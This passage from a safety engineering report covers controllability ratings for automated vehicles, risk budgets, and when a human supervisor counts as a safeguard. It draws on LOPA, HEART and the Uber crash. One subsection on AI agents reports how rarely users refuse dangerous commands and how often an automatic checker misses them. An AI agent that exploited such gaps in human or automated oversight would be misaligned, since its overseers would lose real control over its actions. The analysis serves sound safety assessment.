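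The study's table has no column for slow vans among people on foot. Many real yards work like this, including the one where the example van drives at 10 km/h past loaders and visitors. A team assessing such a yard has to work out the rating itself from S, E and C.

The B ratings in the last column are less convincing. Pandey and colleagues explain that obstacle detection and braking are rated only B because the van's automatic emergency braking provides "a degree of controllability". They do not publish the three classes behind each rating, but these can be partly inferred from their sum. With S3, exposure and controllability must add up to 6 for ASIL C and 5 for ASIL B. If exposure is the same, emergency braking lowers the controllability rating by one class.

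ISO 26262 defines controllability in terms of the driver or other people at risk. Extending it to a machine causes a problem here because the van's emergency braking depends on a signal from its own obstacle detector. One of the two B ratings is for failure of that detector, and the other is for failure of the brakes. Emergency braking would not work properly in either case, so it cannot make those failures controllable. If the detector failed, the depot's sensors might still stop the van, but the team should claim that as a separate safeguard and show that it works. Without the controllability credit, both goals would be ASIL C.

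Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, warn against a related mistake, which is counting a fallback twice. A team normally rates a hazard first and then adds safety measures to meet the rating. If it uses a fallback to lower the rating, it generally cannot use the same fallback to meet the lower rating's requirements. Shinde and colleagues allow an exception if the fallback is part of the system's definition from the start and the team can justify that it will be available in the hazardous event.

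They think driverless vehicles still need some form of controllability, and they base it on two kinds of evidence. "Transferability" is how reliably the vehicle can switch to a fallback and reach a safe state in time, rated from T0 (best) to T3. "Predictability" is how well other road users can tell what the vehicle will do before they have to respond, rated from P0 (best) to P3. The combined class is the T number, plus one for P2 or two for P3, capped at 3.

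For example, a lorry that can normally pull onto the hard shoulder after a fault might be T1. On a bridge with no hard shoulder, it can stop only in its lane, which might be T2. If following drivers also find its braking hard to anticipate (P2), the result is 2 + 1 = 3, the same as having nobody in control. Shinde and colleagues would record both the designed T1 and the achievable T2, so that readers can see where the road prevents the lorry from stopping as designed. They describe the formula as illustrative and intend it to support ISO's rating, not replace it. The formula at least makes explicit how well other road users can react to an empty vehicle, which Stolte and colleagues had to estimate.

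### Ratings inherited from a vehicle with a driver

The depot vans are ordinary delivery vans with factory brakes, steering and throttle. The manufacturer presumably assumed somebody would be driving when it rated those parts. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, warn that an automated system inherits all such assumptions when engineers install it in an existing vehicle. The automation now has to do whatever the driver was supposed to do about a fault.

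Their examples include pressing the brake pedal much harder after the power assistance fails, controlling the car after a tyre bursts, and stopping it by starlight after the headlights go out. Suppose a supplier rated the loss of brake assistance as S3, E3 and C1, because almost any driver would press harder. The total of 7 gives ASIL A. If the automation cannot apply the extra force, the controllability rating becomes C3 and the total rises to 9. The same part would then need ASIL C, although it may still be certified only to ASIL A.

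A company that adds automation to another manufacturer's vehicle may have no access to the original analysis. Koopman, Kane and Black recommend that the company study the base vehicle's failures with methods such as FMEA and HAZOP, and assume that any defect reported in comparable production vehicles could also occur in its own. Such defects have included sudden acceleration, slow brakes and a drivetrain that reported the opposite of the car's actual direction.

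According to *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025), component suppliers face stricter requirements in automated vehicles even for parts that contribute nothing to the automation and work and fail in the same ways as before. This raises development costs and makes the parts harder to reuse. Suppliers can fairly object to the cost, but if a part's low rating depended on a driver's response, that rating isn't justified in a car without a driver. A vehicle manufacturer can avoid redesigning the part by showing that something else now does what the driver did.

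When a driver remains on board, the inherited assumption is harder to spot. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, point out that the standard risk model treats the driver as part of the control loop and therefore always aware of the situation. In their model, a human and a machine share the loop, each with its own view of the road. The model divides driving into strategy (such as planning a route), manoeuvring (such as following another car) and control (such as steering). For each task, the analyst records whether the human or the machine does it, which of them monitors it, and which could notice danger and act.

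The model shows how the two views can differ for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. When another car starts to cut in, an attentive driver sees it coming, but the system does not brake until the car is well into the lane. By then, more braking may be needed than the system is allowed to apply. A driver who trusted the system would have to correct it late and hard, so drivers' usual ability to handle a car cutting in is not good evidence for C1.

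Monkhouse and colleagues also found that an established list of driving tasks left out two jobs because it described manual driving. The missing jobs were using the automation only where it is suitable and monitoring it, and both require the driver to know what the system can do. Two Audi models had similarly named traffic jam features, but only one could follow a queue of cars around a stranded vehicle. A driver used to the more capable version might wait too long to step in when driving the other, so controllability can depend on which car the driver owned before.

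The model does not produce a rating. It cannot yet represent how long people take to regain control, and Monkhouse and colleagues say it needs an accompanying method before analysts can use it as a tool. For now it is most useful for checking a claimed C1, because the team has to name the person monitoring the task.

### How much expert ratings vary

Khastgir and colleagues tested how much competent teams disagree about these classes by having three groups of four experienced engineers rate two failures of a driverless pod. The pod had a top speed of 25 km/h and an emergency stop button, but no pedals or safety driver.

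For a pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, the groups' first ratings ranged from A to C. After some engineers changed groups, two groups chose C and the third chose QM, a difference of three steps. The first-round ratings for unintended braking ranged from QM to B.

Khastgir and colleagues then gave the groups rules for rating severity and controllability, based on measures such as speed, distance and time to collision. In the next round, the three groups gave three different ratings for each event. After the groups were changed again, all three gave unintended braking a rating of A, although one had chosen S2 for severity and the others S1. Exposure ratings also varied. The organisers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everybody to choose E4.

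The rules also had problems. For a pod with strong brakes, less than six metres and less than a second from a collision, they gave C2 below 11 km/h but C1 between 11 and 16 km/h, which rates the slower pod as harder to control. They also based controllability on how hard the pod could brake so, like the depot study, they counted a machine's abilities towards this rating.

The workshop is good evidence that ratings vary, but weaker evidence on whether better rules would help, because it had only three groups, shortened rules and little information about the pod. The engineers attributed the variation to differences in experience, training and culture. Because each change of class can move the ASIL by a full step, a team should record the reason for every class, as Stolte and colleagues did. A reviewer who sees the reason can ask whether a person changing a wheel would really step aside, which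 is hard to do from "C1" alone.

### Budgets for incidents instead of ratings for situations

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that rating situations one by one is unsuitable for automated driving. A car that makes its own decisions can get into a virtually unlimited number of situations, so no team can show that its list is complete. The car also influences its own exposure, which ISO 26262 treats as a fixed input. For example, if it slows down beside parked vans, it will have to brake hard for children less often. The ratings also assume that each situation is equally common everywhere, but snow and pedestrians are more common in some places than others.

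Their last objection is that whether a fault is a hazard depends on how the car responds to it. A fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² is dangerous with a human driver, who expects the brakes to do more. An automated car that detects the fault can slow down and leave a larger gap.

*Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262 does not specify the level of acceptable risk behind its ASILs or how much risk reduction each ASIL must achieve.

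Warg and colleagues propose starting with that acceptable level. The developer sets a limit on how often each class of consequence may occur, such as light injury, serious injury and death. It then divides all possible incidents into types that don't overlap, for example by who is hit and at what speed. Near misses, such as a car coming within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h, can have a limit too. Each type gets a maximum frequency, which becomes a safety goal. For each class of consequence, the developer multiplies each type's frequency by the share of its incidents that lead to that consequence, and the sum must stay within the limit.

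Here is how this might work for a fleet of vans in a depot yard. The numbers are invented, and frequencies are per million operating hours.

| Incident type | Proposed limit | Light injuries | Serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a person in the open yard below 5 km/h | 8 | 5.6 (70%) | 2.4 (30%) | 0 |
| Hits a person in the open yard at 5 km/h or more | 4 | 2.0 (50%) | 1.6 (40%) | 0.4 (10%) |
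| Crushes a person against the dock at any speed | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 (50%) | 0.2 (50%) |
| Total | | 7.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Budget | | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

The proposal meets the budgets for injuries but exceeds the budget for deaths. The team could lower the limit for faster collisions from 4 to 3, which would bring deaths down to 0.5. The safety goal would then be no more than three such collisions per million hours, whether caused by a broken sensor, a software error or a camera that works as designed but cannot see in glare.

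To turn this into a requirement for the van, the team has to know how often people get in its way. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) does this for public roads, with budgets based on Swedish pedestrian injury data and different exposure rates for urban and motorway driving. If somebody steps in front of a van once every 10 hours, there are 100,000 encounters in a million hours, and no more than one in about 33,000 may end in a faster collision. If a fence reduces encounters to one every 100 hours, which the depot can check by measuring, the limit rises to one in about 3,300.

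Such small probabilities are hard to demonstrate, but combining sensors helps. Werling and colleagues give an example with three sensors, where the car brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor never misses the pedestrian, the second misses once and the third misses twice. If their misses are independent, the combined system would fail about 11 times in a million encounters. Testing the system as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a single failure to support the same estimate. The smaller test is enough only if the misses are independent, and heavy fog could blind more than one sensor at once.

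A risk norm still requires difficult judgements. Somebody has to decide how many deaths are acceptable, and Warg and colleagues expect this to be controversial, although they argue that the same decision is implicit in current standards. The totals can also hide unfairness. A car could meet its budget for deaths even if most of the people it killed were children, which Warg and colleagues say would hardly be acceptable. Engineers still have to analyse situations and failures, but they do it when designing the car to meet the goals instead of when setting them.

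The norm has no separate rating for controllability. If people can get out of the way or stop the machine, this appears only as fewer or milder collisions. To get credit for a supervisor, a team would need evidence of how often that person acts in time, rather than simply choosing C1.

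## How far a human supervisor can be counted as a safeguard

A team that counts a supervisor as a safeguard needs to know how often that person would prevent harm in time. A C1 rating in ISO 26262 assumes that at least 99% of drivers would. The process industries usually assume that an operator answering an alarm will succeed no more than 90% of the time. In a 2026 experiment on AI agents, people stopped fewer than 14% of dangerous commands. These figures describe very different tasks, so a team cannot use one without checking that the conditions behind it also hold for its own machine.

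### From demands to injuries

A demand is an event in which the automation fails or meets its limits and something else must prevent harm. Suppose a supervisor in the depot office watches the delivery van on live video and has a stop button. A demand occurs whenever the van's software misses a loader who has stepped into its path. The basic formula is:

> harm rate = demand rate × probability that the supervisor fails to prevent harm × probability of harm otherwise

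The last factor accounts for misses that injure nobody, for instance because the loader happens to step back. If the van produces one demand per 1,000 hours, the supervisor misses one in ten, and one miss in a hundred injures somebody, the injury rate is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one per million hours. The table shows how this rate changes when the company changes the van or the supervision.

| Case | Demands per 1,000 hours | Share missed | Injuries per million hours |
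|---|---|---|---|
| Original van with its supervisor | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| Original van, no supervisor | 1 | 100% | 10 |
| Van with ten times fewer demands, no supervisor | 0.1 | 100% | 1 |
| Van with ten times fewer demands, less alert supervisor | 0.1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Van with five times fewer demands, less alert supervisor | 0.2 | 60% | 1.2 |

Without the supervisor, the van must produce a tenth as many demands just to keep the risk the same. If the company keeps a supervisor who has so little to do that they miss half the demands, the same tenfold reduction only halves the risk. In the last row, the van fails a fifth as often as the original but injures more people. A reduction of more than tenfold would lower the risk whatever the supervisor did, because the share of missed demands cannot exceed 100%. With a smaller reduction, the result depends on how much the supervisor's attention declines.

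The formula multiplies averages, so it can understate the risk if demands cluster in the hours when the supervisor performs worst. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) estimates that human reliability varies by a factor of about 2.4 over the day, peaking around 16:00 and reaching its lowest point around 03:00. Suppose the van's supervisor misses 5% of demands by day and 15% at night, an average of 10%. If nine in ten demands happen at night because the cameras work worst then, the supervisor misses 14% of all demands.

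### The conditions for taking credit

Chemical plants and fuel depots use a formal procedure called layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide when an operator counts as a safeguard. The team starts with how often a fault occurs, multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed, and compares the result with a target. A safeguard counts only if it can stop the accident by itself, does not depend on the other safeguards or on whatever failed first, and leaves records that somebody can audit.

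UK fuel depots began submitting these analyses to regulators after an accident at the Buncefield depot in December 2005. A petrol tank overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded, according to *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011). The Process Safety Leadership Group, a joint body of industry and regulators, then wrote guidance on the method. Its *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) gives an operator's response to an ordinary alarm a failure probability of at least 0.1, a limit taken from BS EN 61511-1, the process industries' standard for automatic safety systems.

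The UK workplace safety regulator, HSE, uses the same limit. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm with a human response as reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. A company that claims more has to manage the whole arrangement, person included, as a safety instrumented system and provide far more evidence. Even then, the Leadership Group supports a recommendation to cap the claimed reduction at a factor of 100.

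The 0.1 probability of failure covers everything from the sensor to the valve. If the alarm equipment fails in 3% of demands and the valve in 2%, the operator can fail in only about 5% before the total exceeds 10%. The Leadership Group also expects a higher probability if time is short or conditions are difficult.

To earn any credit, the arrangement has to meet several conditions:

- **An independent warning.** If a tank gauge has failed, an alarm from the same gauge does not count.
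- **Enough time.** The operator must finish the whole response before the accident becomes unavoidable.
- **A clear action.** Written instructions state what to do, and the equipment for doing it still works. The Leadership Group advises caution if the operator would first have to ask a superior.
- **Training and practice.** The operator has rehearsed the response, and the company has records of the results.
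- **Somebody there.** An operator is always present and free to respond.

Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, adds that a company should not count on people to correct their own mistakes, because the fatigue or distraction that caused a mistake may still be present. In the depot, if the supervisor approves a bad route for the van, the team should not count the same supervisor's ability to notice the mistake and press stop as a safeguard.

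Many supervised machines do not reliably warn the supervisor of danger. A tank alarm alerts the operator to a problem, but a van that has not detected a loader cannot raise an alarm about it. The supervisor has to notice the danger without help, which is harder than responding to an alarm, the task on which the usual risk reduction factor of 10 is based.

### The time test

The Leadership Group divides an operator's response into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. The test for a person supervising a machine is whether they can notice, decide and act in less than the time available.

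At a fuel depot, engineers can convert this time into a height. In one of the guidance's examples, a tank fills at 2.43 metres an hour. The company timed its staff in emergency exercises and chose a cautious response time of 10 minutes for every tank. The level rises 0.4 metres in that time, so the alarm has to sound while the fuel is still at least 0.4 metres below the point of overflow.

The longer the supervisor takes to respond, the farther the van travels. Suppose a loader steps out 10 metres ahead, the software fails to detect them, and the brakes can slow the van by 3 metres per second every second. The supervisor needs 1.0 second to notice, 0.8 to decide and 0.4 to press the button. Video delay and the return signal add 0.3 seconds each, for a total of 2.8 seconds.

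| | At 10 km/h | At 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | 1.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Time available before braking must begin | 3.1 s | 7.0 s |
| Time the supervisor needs | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Half of the time available | 1.6 s | 3.5 s |

At 10 km/h the supervisor passes the basic test with only 0.3 seconds to spare, so a glance at another screen would cause a failure. Bridges recommends that the response take no more than half the available time, and the van meets that limit only at the lower speed. A team can therefore make a supervisor more useful by slowing the machine down.

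Bridges also wants operators to have more than 5 minutes to respond from the control room, or 10 if somebody has to go out into the plant. A van at 10 km/h travels more than 800 metres in 5 minutes. The factor of 10 comes from an industry in which operators usually have minutes to respond, so a team should not apply it to a supervisor who has three seconds unless it has tested supervisors responding within that time.

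In SPAR-H, a method the US nuclear regulator uses to estimate human error, analysts similarly compare the time available with the time required. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) describes five levels of available time: inadequate, barely adequate, nominal (a small margin), extra, and expansive (a margin longer than the response itself). On the ratio alone, the van supervisor's time would be nominal at 10 km/h and expansive at 5 km/h. But for diagnosis, "extra" also requires more than 30 minutes, so the supervisor's time could not be rated "extra" at either speed.

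### What the supervisor can see

At Buncefield, the tank's gauge stuck, so the screen showed a steady level while petrol kept flowing in, and the alarms that relied on the gauge did not sound. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it did not work. Control room staff could have been fully alert and still seen nothing wrong on that screen.

A supervisor who sees only the system's own sensor data has the same problem. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016), by a specialist at the regulator's laboratory, lists cases in which HSE would not accept credit for an operator, including when the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, has to use another safeguard's valve, or has other demands on their time. For the van, the equivalent of a shared valve is a stop command that passes through the computer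 that has just frozen.

| What the supervisor watches | Failures they might catch | Failures that affect them too |
|---|---|---|
| A map of the objects the software has detected | A bad route around a detected object | Anything the software misses, since it is not on the map |
| Video from the van's own camera | A person in the picture whom the software misread | Dirt on the lens, glare or a frozen image |
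| Video from a separate camera in the yard | Those above, and a blocked lens on the van | Fog, or a network failure |
| The yard itself, from beside the van | Most of those above, and unusual sounds or smells | Darkness, or a parked lorry in the way |

A supervisor who watches video from the van's own camera is partly independent of the perception system, because a person interprets a picture differently from software. The supervisor would probably recognise the worker in yellow clothing whom a poorly trained perception system missed. The team could count the supervisor as a safeguard against that type of failure, but not against a dirty lens, which would degrade the picture for both.

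The Leadership Group makes the same point about people who check each other's work. If both rely on the same wrong information, the check has no benefit. For each error, the analyst should ask what would alert the checker but did not alert the person who made the error. The group also warns that people may take less care when they know somebody will check. A loader who believes the office is watching may look round less often before stepping behind the van.

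Other demands on a supervisor's time are easy to underestimate because they tend to come at the same time. Larwood and colleagues based their air traffic example on a December 2023 incident in which an aircraft had declared a fuel emergency. It could have landed earlier, but the controller had a heavy, complex workload and missed the opportunity.

### Estimating the share of misses

If a company has no records of its own, it can estimate the share of misses with a human reliability method. One of the most widely used is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which dates from 1985. The analyst chooses one of nine general types of task, each with a basic error probability, and then increases it for conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges how much of it applies, from 0 to 1:

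> error probability = basic probability × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1], with one bracket for each condition

Bell and Williams give maximum multipliers of about 17 for an unfamiliar task, 11 for time pressure, 4 for distraction and 1.4 for boredom. Suppose a team treats pressing the van's stop button as a routine, well-practised and rapid task, for which HEART's basic error probability is 0.02. The proportions below are invented.

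| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion that applies | Resulting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 11 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Distraction | 4 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Boredom | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The estimate is 0.02 × 5 × 2 × 1.2, or 0.24, so the supervisor would miss about one demand in four. If the team slowed the van, reducing the proportion for time pressure to 0.1, the estimate would fall to just under 0.1.

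Without the conditions, the answer would have been 0.02, a twelfth of the result with them. Chambers and Pearson found this mistake in real studies, where companies took a basic probability from HEART and left out the conditions. Others claimed an error probability of 0.001, which HSE's specialists consider very low and would accept only with strong evidence. One engineer said his company had always used its figures, but he did not know where they came from.

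Bell and Williams checked HEART against decades of newer research. They searched about 25,000 papers, found 180 with usable error data, and kept 32 of the 38 original conditions unchanged. The size of some effects is still uncertain, and the proportions are a matter of judgement, so HEART is more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting an accident rate. A team that uses historical data instead has to avoid counting the benefits of training, alarms and procedures twice, because the people in the data already had them, as Chambers and Pearson point out.

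### Watching for something that rarely happens

Methods such as HEART start from the task and then adjust for the conditions. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automation makes the task itself unsuitable for people. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and Bainbridge cited research in which effective attention lasted only about half an hour. They also lose skill at tasks they no longer perform, and they are most likely to need that skill when something unusual has happened and the task is hardest.

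Experiments mostly support the argument. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the system functioned. When it failed, they performed worse and understood the situation less well. These disadvantages appeared mainly when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing or carrying out an action. A designer who wants a capable supervisor therefore has a reason to leave some decisions to that person, although doing so loses part of the benefit in normal operation.

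In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers take control from automation. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, with means in individual experiments ranging from under a second to almost 20. People took longer when they had been using a handheld device, and responded faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Most participants were in simulators and heard or saw a request to take over. For the time test, an assessor needs the time within which nearly everybody responds, rather than the average, because half the drivers or more may be slower than a design based on the average assumes. Conditions with longer average times also tended to have a wider spread.

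A supervisor who is watching the road may still fail to respond. In a 2018 test-track study, Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour and then failed to avoid an object in its lane. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Many had expected the car to deal with it.

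### The Uber test vehicle

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. It was driving itself with a supervisor at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the final seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The vehicle's radar detected Herzberg. The software did not recognise her as a pedestrian and kept changing its classification, so it could not predict her path |
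| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a collision was imminent, but held back its response for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms |
| About 1 second | The supervisor, who had been looking down, looked back at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | The vehicle sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds | The supervisor started to steer |

The investigators concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The supervisor had been looking at a mobile phone for much of the trip, and the Board gave this distraction as the probable cause. The arrangement might have passed the time test on paper, but only if the supervisor noticed Herzberg without help, because a person who waited for the alert had 0.2 seconds to react.

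Uber's other decisions meant that it relied almost entirely on the supervisor for safety. It switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and about five months before the crash it reduced the crew from two people to one. Managers could review in-car video but rarely did. The Board listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its supervisors and failure to address overreliance on automation as contributing factors. In LOPA terms, Uber gave one person full credit as a safeguard without practice drills, an early warning or an audit.

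### Approving the actions of AI agents

Companies that make AI agents can measure supervision on a much larger scale, because their software records each request and response. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading the requests.

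Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. A supervisor who misses 86.4% of dangerous commands on average reduces the harm rate by a factor of only about 1.2, compared with 10 for a well-managed alarm.

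Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automatic checker, which blocked 937 and missed 116. The human reviewers stopped only six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. The numbers are small, but the commands that were hard for the software seem to have been hard for people too. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would therefore overstate the protection a human reviewer adds.

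Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the automatic checker the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a programmer's comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests lead people to approve without thinking. Willison also points out that the checker would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about protection from attackers.

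People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans may have been unwanted rather than dangerous, so the figures do not measure how many harmful plans people would catch. They suggest, however, that an agent should ask less often and about more at a time. As Larwood and colleagues suggest, a company could also monitor supervisors for unusual patterns of acceptance, such as approving every request within a second.

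Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rises to more than 40% by the time users have had around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

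That interpretation is plausible, but interrupting an agent does not necessarily prevent harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The study does not report how many dangerous actions users failed to interrupt, which is the number required for the harm-rate formula.

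On Anthropic's public interface for developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, so an assessor should not assume that supervision increases with difficulty. The agent can help by asking questions, and Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. However, Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. A question from the agent is also not an independent warning.

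### Accidents that supervisors prevented

Some supervisors have prevented very serious harm. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve many more, and ground radar did not confirm the launch. He correctly reported a false alarm. Petrov had information from outside the warning system, as well as general knowledge that its designers had not programmed into it.

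Bridges considers a human operator's ability to diagnose false alarms a main reason to use human responses in chemical plants. An automatic trip would act on a faulty reading every time, and an unnecessary shutdown can be expensive and sometimes dangerous.

In other cases, people limit the harm after it has begun. In October 2008, faulty data caused the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to pitch its nose down twice over the Indian Ocean. More than 100 people were injured, but the pilots regained control and landed, and everyone on board survived. Assessors who considered only whether the crew prevented all harm would record the intervention as a failure.

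As Eriksen's near-miss data from ships suggested, accident records leave out most successful interventions. With the numbers from the start of this section, 1,000 demands lead to 900 interventions, 100 misses and one injury. Nine of the 900 interventions prevented an injury, but accident reports include only the one injury that occurred.

To estimate a supervisor's value, a company therefore has to count the demands on the supervisor, including those that ended well. It can log each intervention and use the machine's data to work out what would have happened without it. Some interventions will have been needless, and a company that counted all 900 as prevented injuries would overstate the supervisor's effect a hundredfold. Whether such a record can predict how the machine will perform alone is a separate question.

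### Attention monitoring and drills

A company can reduce the share of misses by monitoring the supervisor's attention. Some cars track the driver's eyes with a camera. If the driver looks away for too long, the car warns them and eventually slows down. The main benefit is that the company no longer has to assume the supervisor is ready, because the system can respond when they are not.

In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered over 3,800 attention reminders. The drivers soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, which shows that reminders change behaviour. But they also learned to satisfy the system with brief responses between other activities. In the same year, the institute rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and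 found 11 poor.

Victor's experiment shows a further limit, because drivers crashed while meeting the usual requirements for attention. Monitoring can detect a supervisor looking at a phone, but it is much harder to detect one who expects the machine to brake.

Drills test the whole response to an alarm. Bridges suggests that each operator may need one drill a year for every alarm the company counts as a safeguard, to keep the probability of failing to respond in time below 0.1. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 29 drills in a row without a failure, because supervisors who failed 10% of the time would still pass all 29 about 5% of the time. Ten supervisors with one drill a year each would need three years to complete that many.

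The drills should also resemble real demands on the supervisor. Supervisors who know a test is coming will watch more closely than on an ordinary day. For the van, the company could insert a recorded image of a loader into the live video at an unpredictable moment and measure how long the supervisor takes to press stop. The company would need a reliable way to prevent the supervisor from mistaking a real loader for a test.

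### Interventions that cause harm

A supervisor can make an accident worse, but the harm-rate formula assumes that a supervisor either prevents harm or makes no difference. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an emergency system automatically started pumping cooling water into the reactor. An instrument reading led the operators to believe there was too much water, so they cut the flow, and part of the reactor core melted.

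The Process Safety Leadership Group similarly warns that sending people to investigate a leak at a fuel depot may put more people inside the vapour cloud when it ignites. It also warns that emergency vehicles and switches can ignite the cloud.

A team can include such cases by adding a second term to the formula, the rate of mistaken interventions multiplied by the probability that one causes harm. Suppose the van's supervisor presses stop needlessly once every 100 hours, and one in 10,000 of these stops injures somebody, perhaps a loader riding in the cargo area. These stops add one injury per million hours. The supervisor is still well worth having for the original van, because the total is two injuries per million hours, compared with ten without supervision.

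The improved van has ten times fewer demands and would cause one injury per million hours without a supervisor. If a supervisor misses half the demands, the van's own failures cause 0.5 injuries per million hours, but needless stops still add 1, for a total of 1.5, so supervision now increases the risk. The company could then make the yard safer by removing the stop button or, preferably, by making it gentler, so that pressing it by mistake slows the van gradually while a real emergency still triggers full braking.

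## Automatic stops and protected zones in place of a human

If the depot removes both the supervisor and the stop button, equipment has to stop the van instead. Besides braking, the van has to detect when it has a fault or has left its operating conditions, choose a response, reach a safe state, stay in it, and move again only after a deliberate restart. A failure at any of these five steps can injure somebody, even if the other four work.

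| Step | What should happen in the yard | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The van registers that its radio link has gone silent | A frozen camera image looks like an empty yard |
| Choose a response | It brakes instead of finishing its route | The software treats a serious fault as a minor one |
| Reach a safe state | It stops short of the footpath | The brakes are the part that has failed |
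| Hold it | The parking brake is on and the drive is off | The van rolls down the loading ramp |
| Restart | A person looks round the van, then presses reset | The van moves off as soon as the link returns |

It is usually easier to detect a fault than to detect that a machine has left its operating conditions. A computer can check many times a second that each sensor is sending data. But when rain starts in a yard that the team assessed only for dry conditions, every part of the van still works. The van therefore needs a way to detect the wet surface, such as a rain sensor or a check for wheel slip. Some conditions can be checked before the machine sets off. For example, ISO requires the brakes and steering of mining machines to be at safe temperatures and pressures before the machines start work in autonomous mode.

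The response should depend on what the machine can still do. Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that has since closed, graded its cars' faults in five "degraded states". A report published by Cruise (2024) describes them:

| State | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor, needs service | Carry on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if needed, and return to base |
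| 3 | Threatens the ability to drive | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system lost | Slow down gradually on the backup system, steering away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | All of the main driving system lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

A more serious fault leaves the car with fewer places to stop. A risk study therefore has to consider a stop in the lane at every point on the route, including tunnels and level crossings.

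### When stopping is not safe

For a van on level ground, the designer can use spring-applied brakes that need power to release, so the van stops and stays put if it loses power. Engineers call this design fail-safe. A fail-operational system must keep working after a fault, and it costs far more because it needs a duplicate of every part that might fail.

A lorry in the fast lane of a motorway needs the second kind, because the traffic behind may hit it if it stops there. Suppose the nearest place to pull off is 500 metres ahead and the lorry slows to 60 km/h to reach it. The journey takes 30 seconds, so after any single failure the lorry must still be able to steer, brake and detect other vehicles for at least that long. The team's safety requirement should specify how long the backup must last, which functions it must cover and which failures it must survive. For example, a second steering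 motor on the same power supply as the first will not work if that supply fails.

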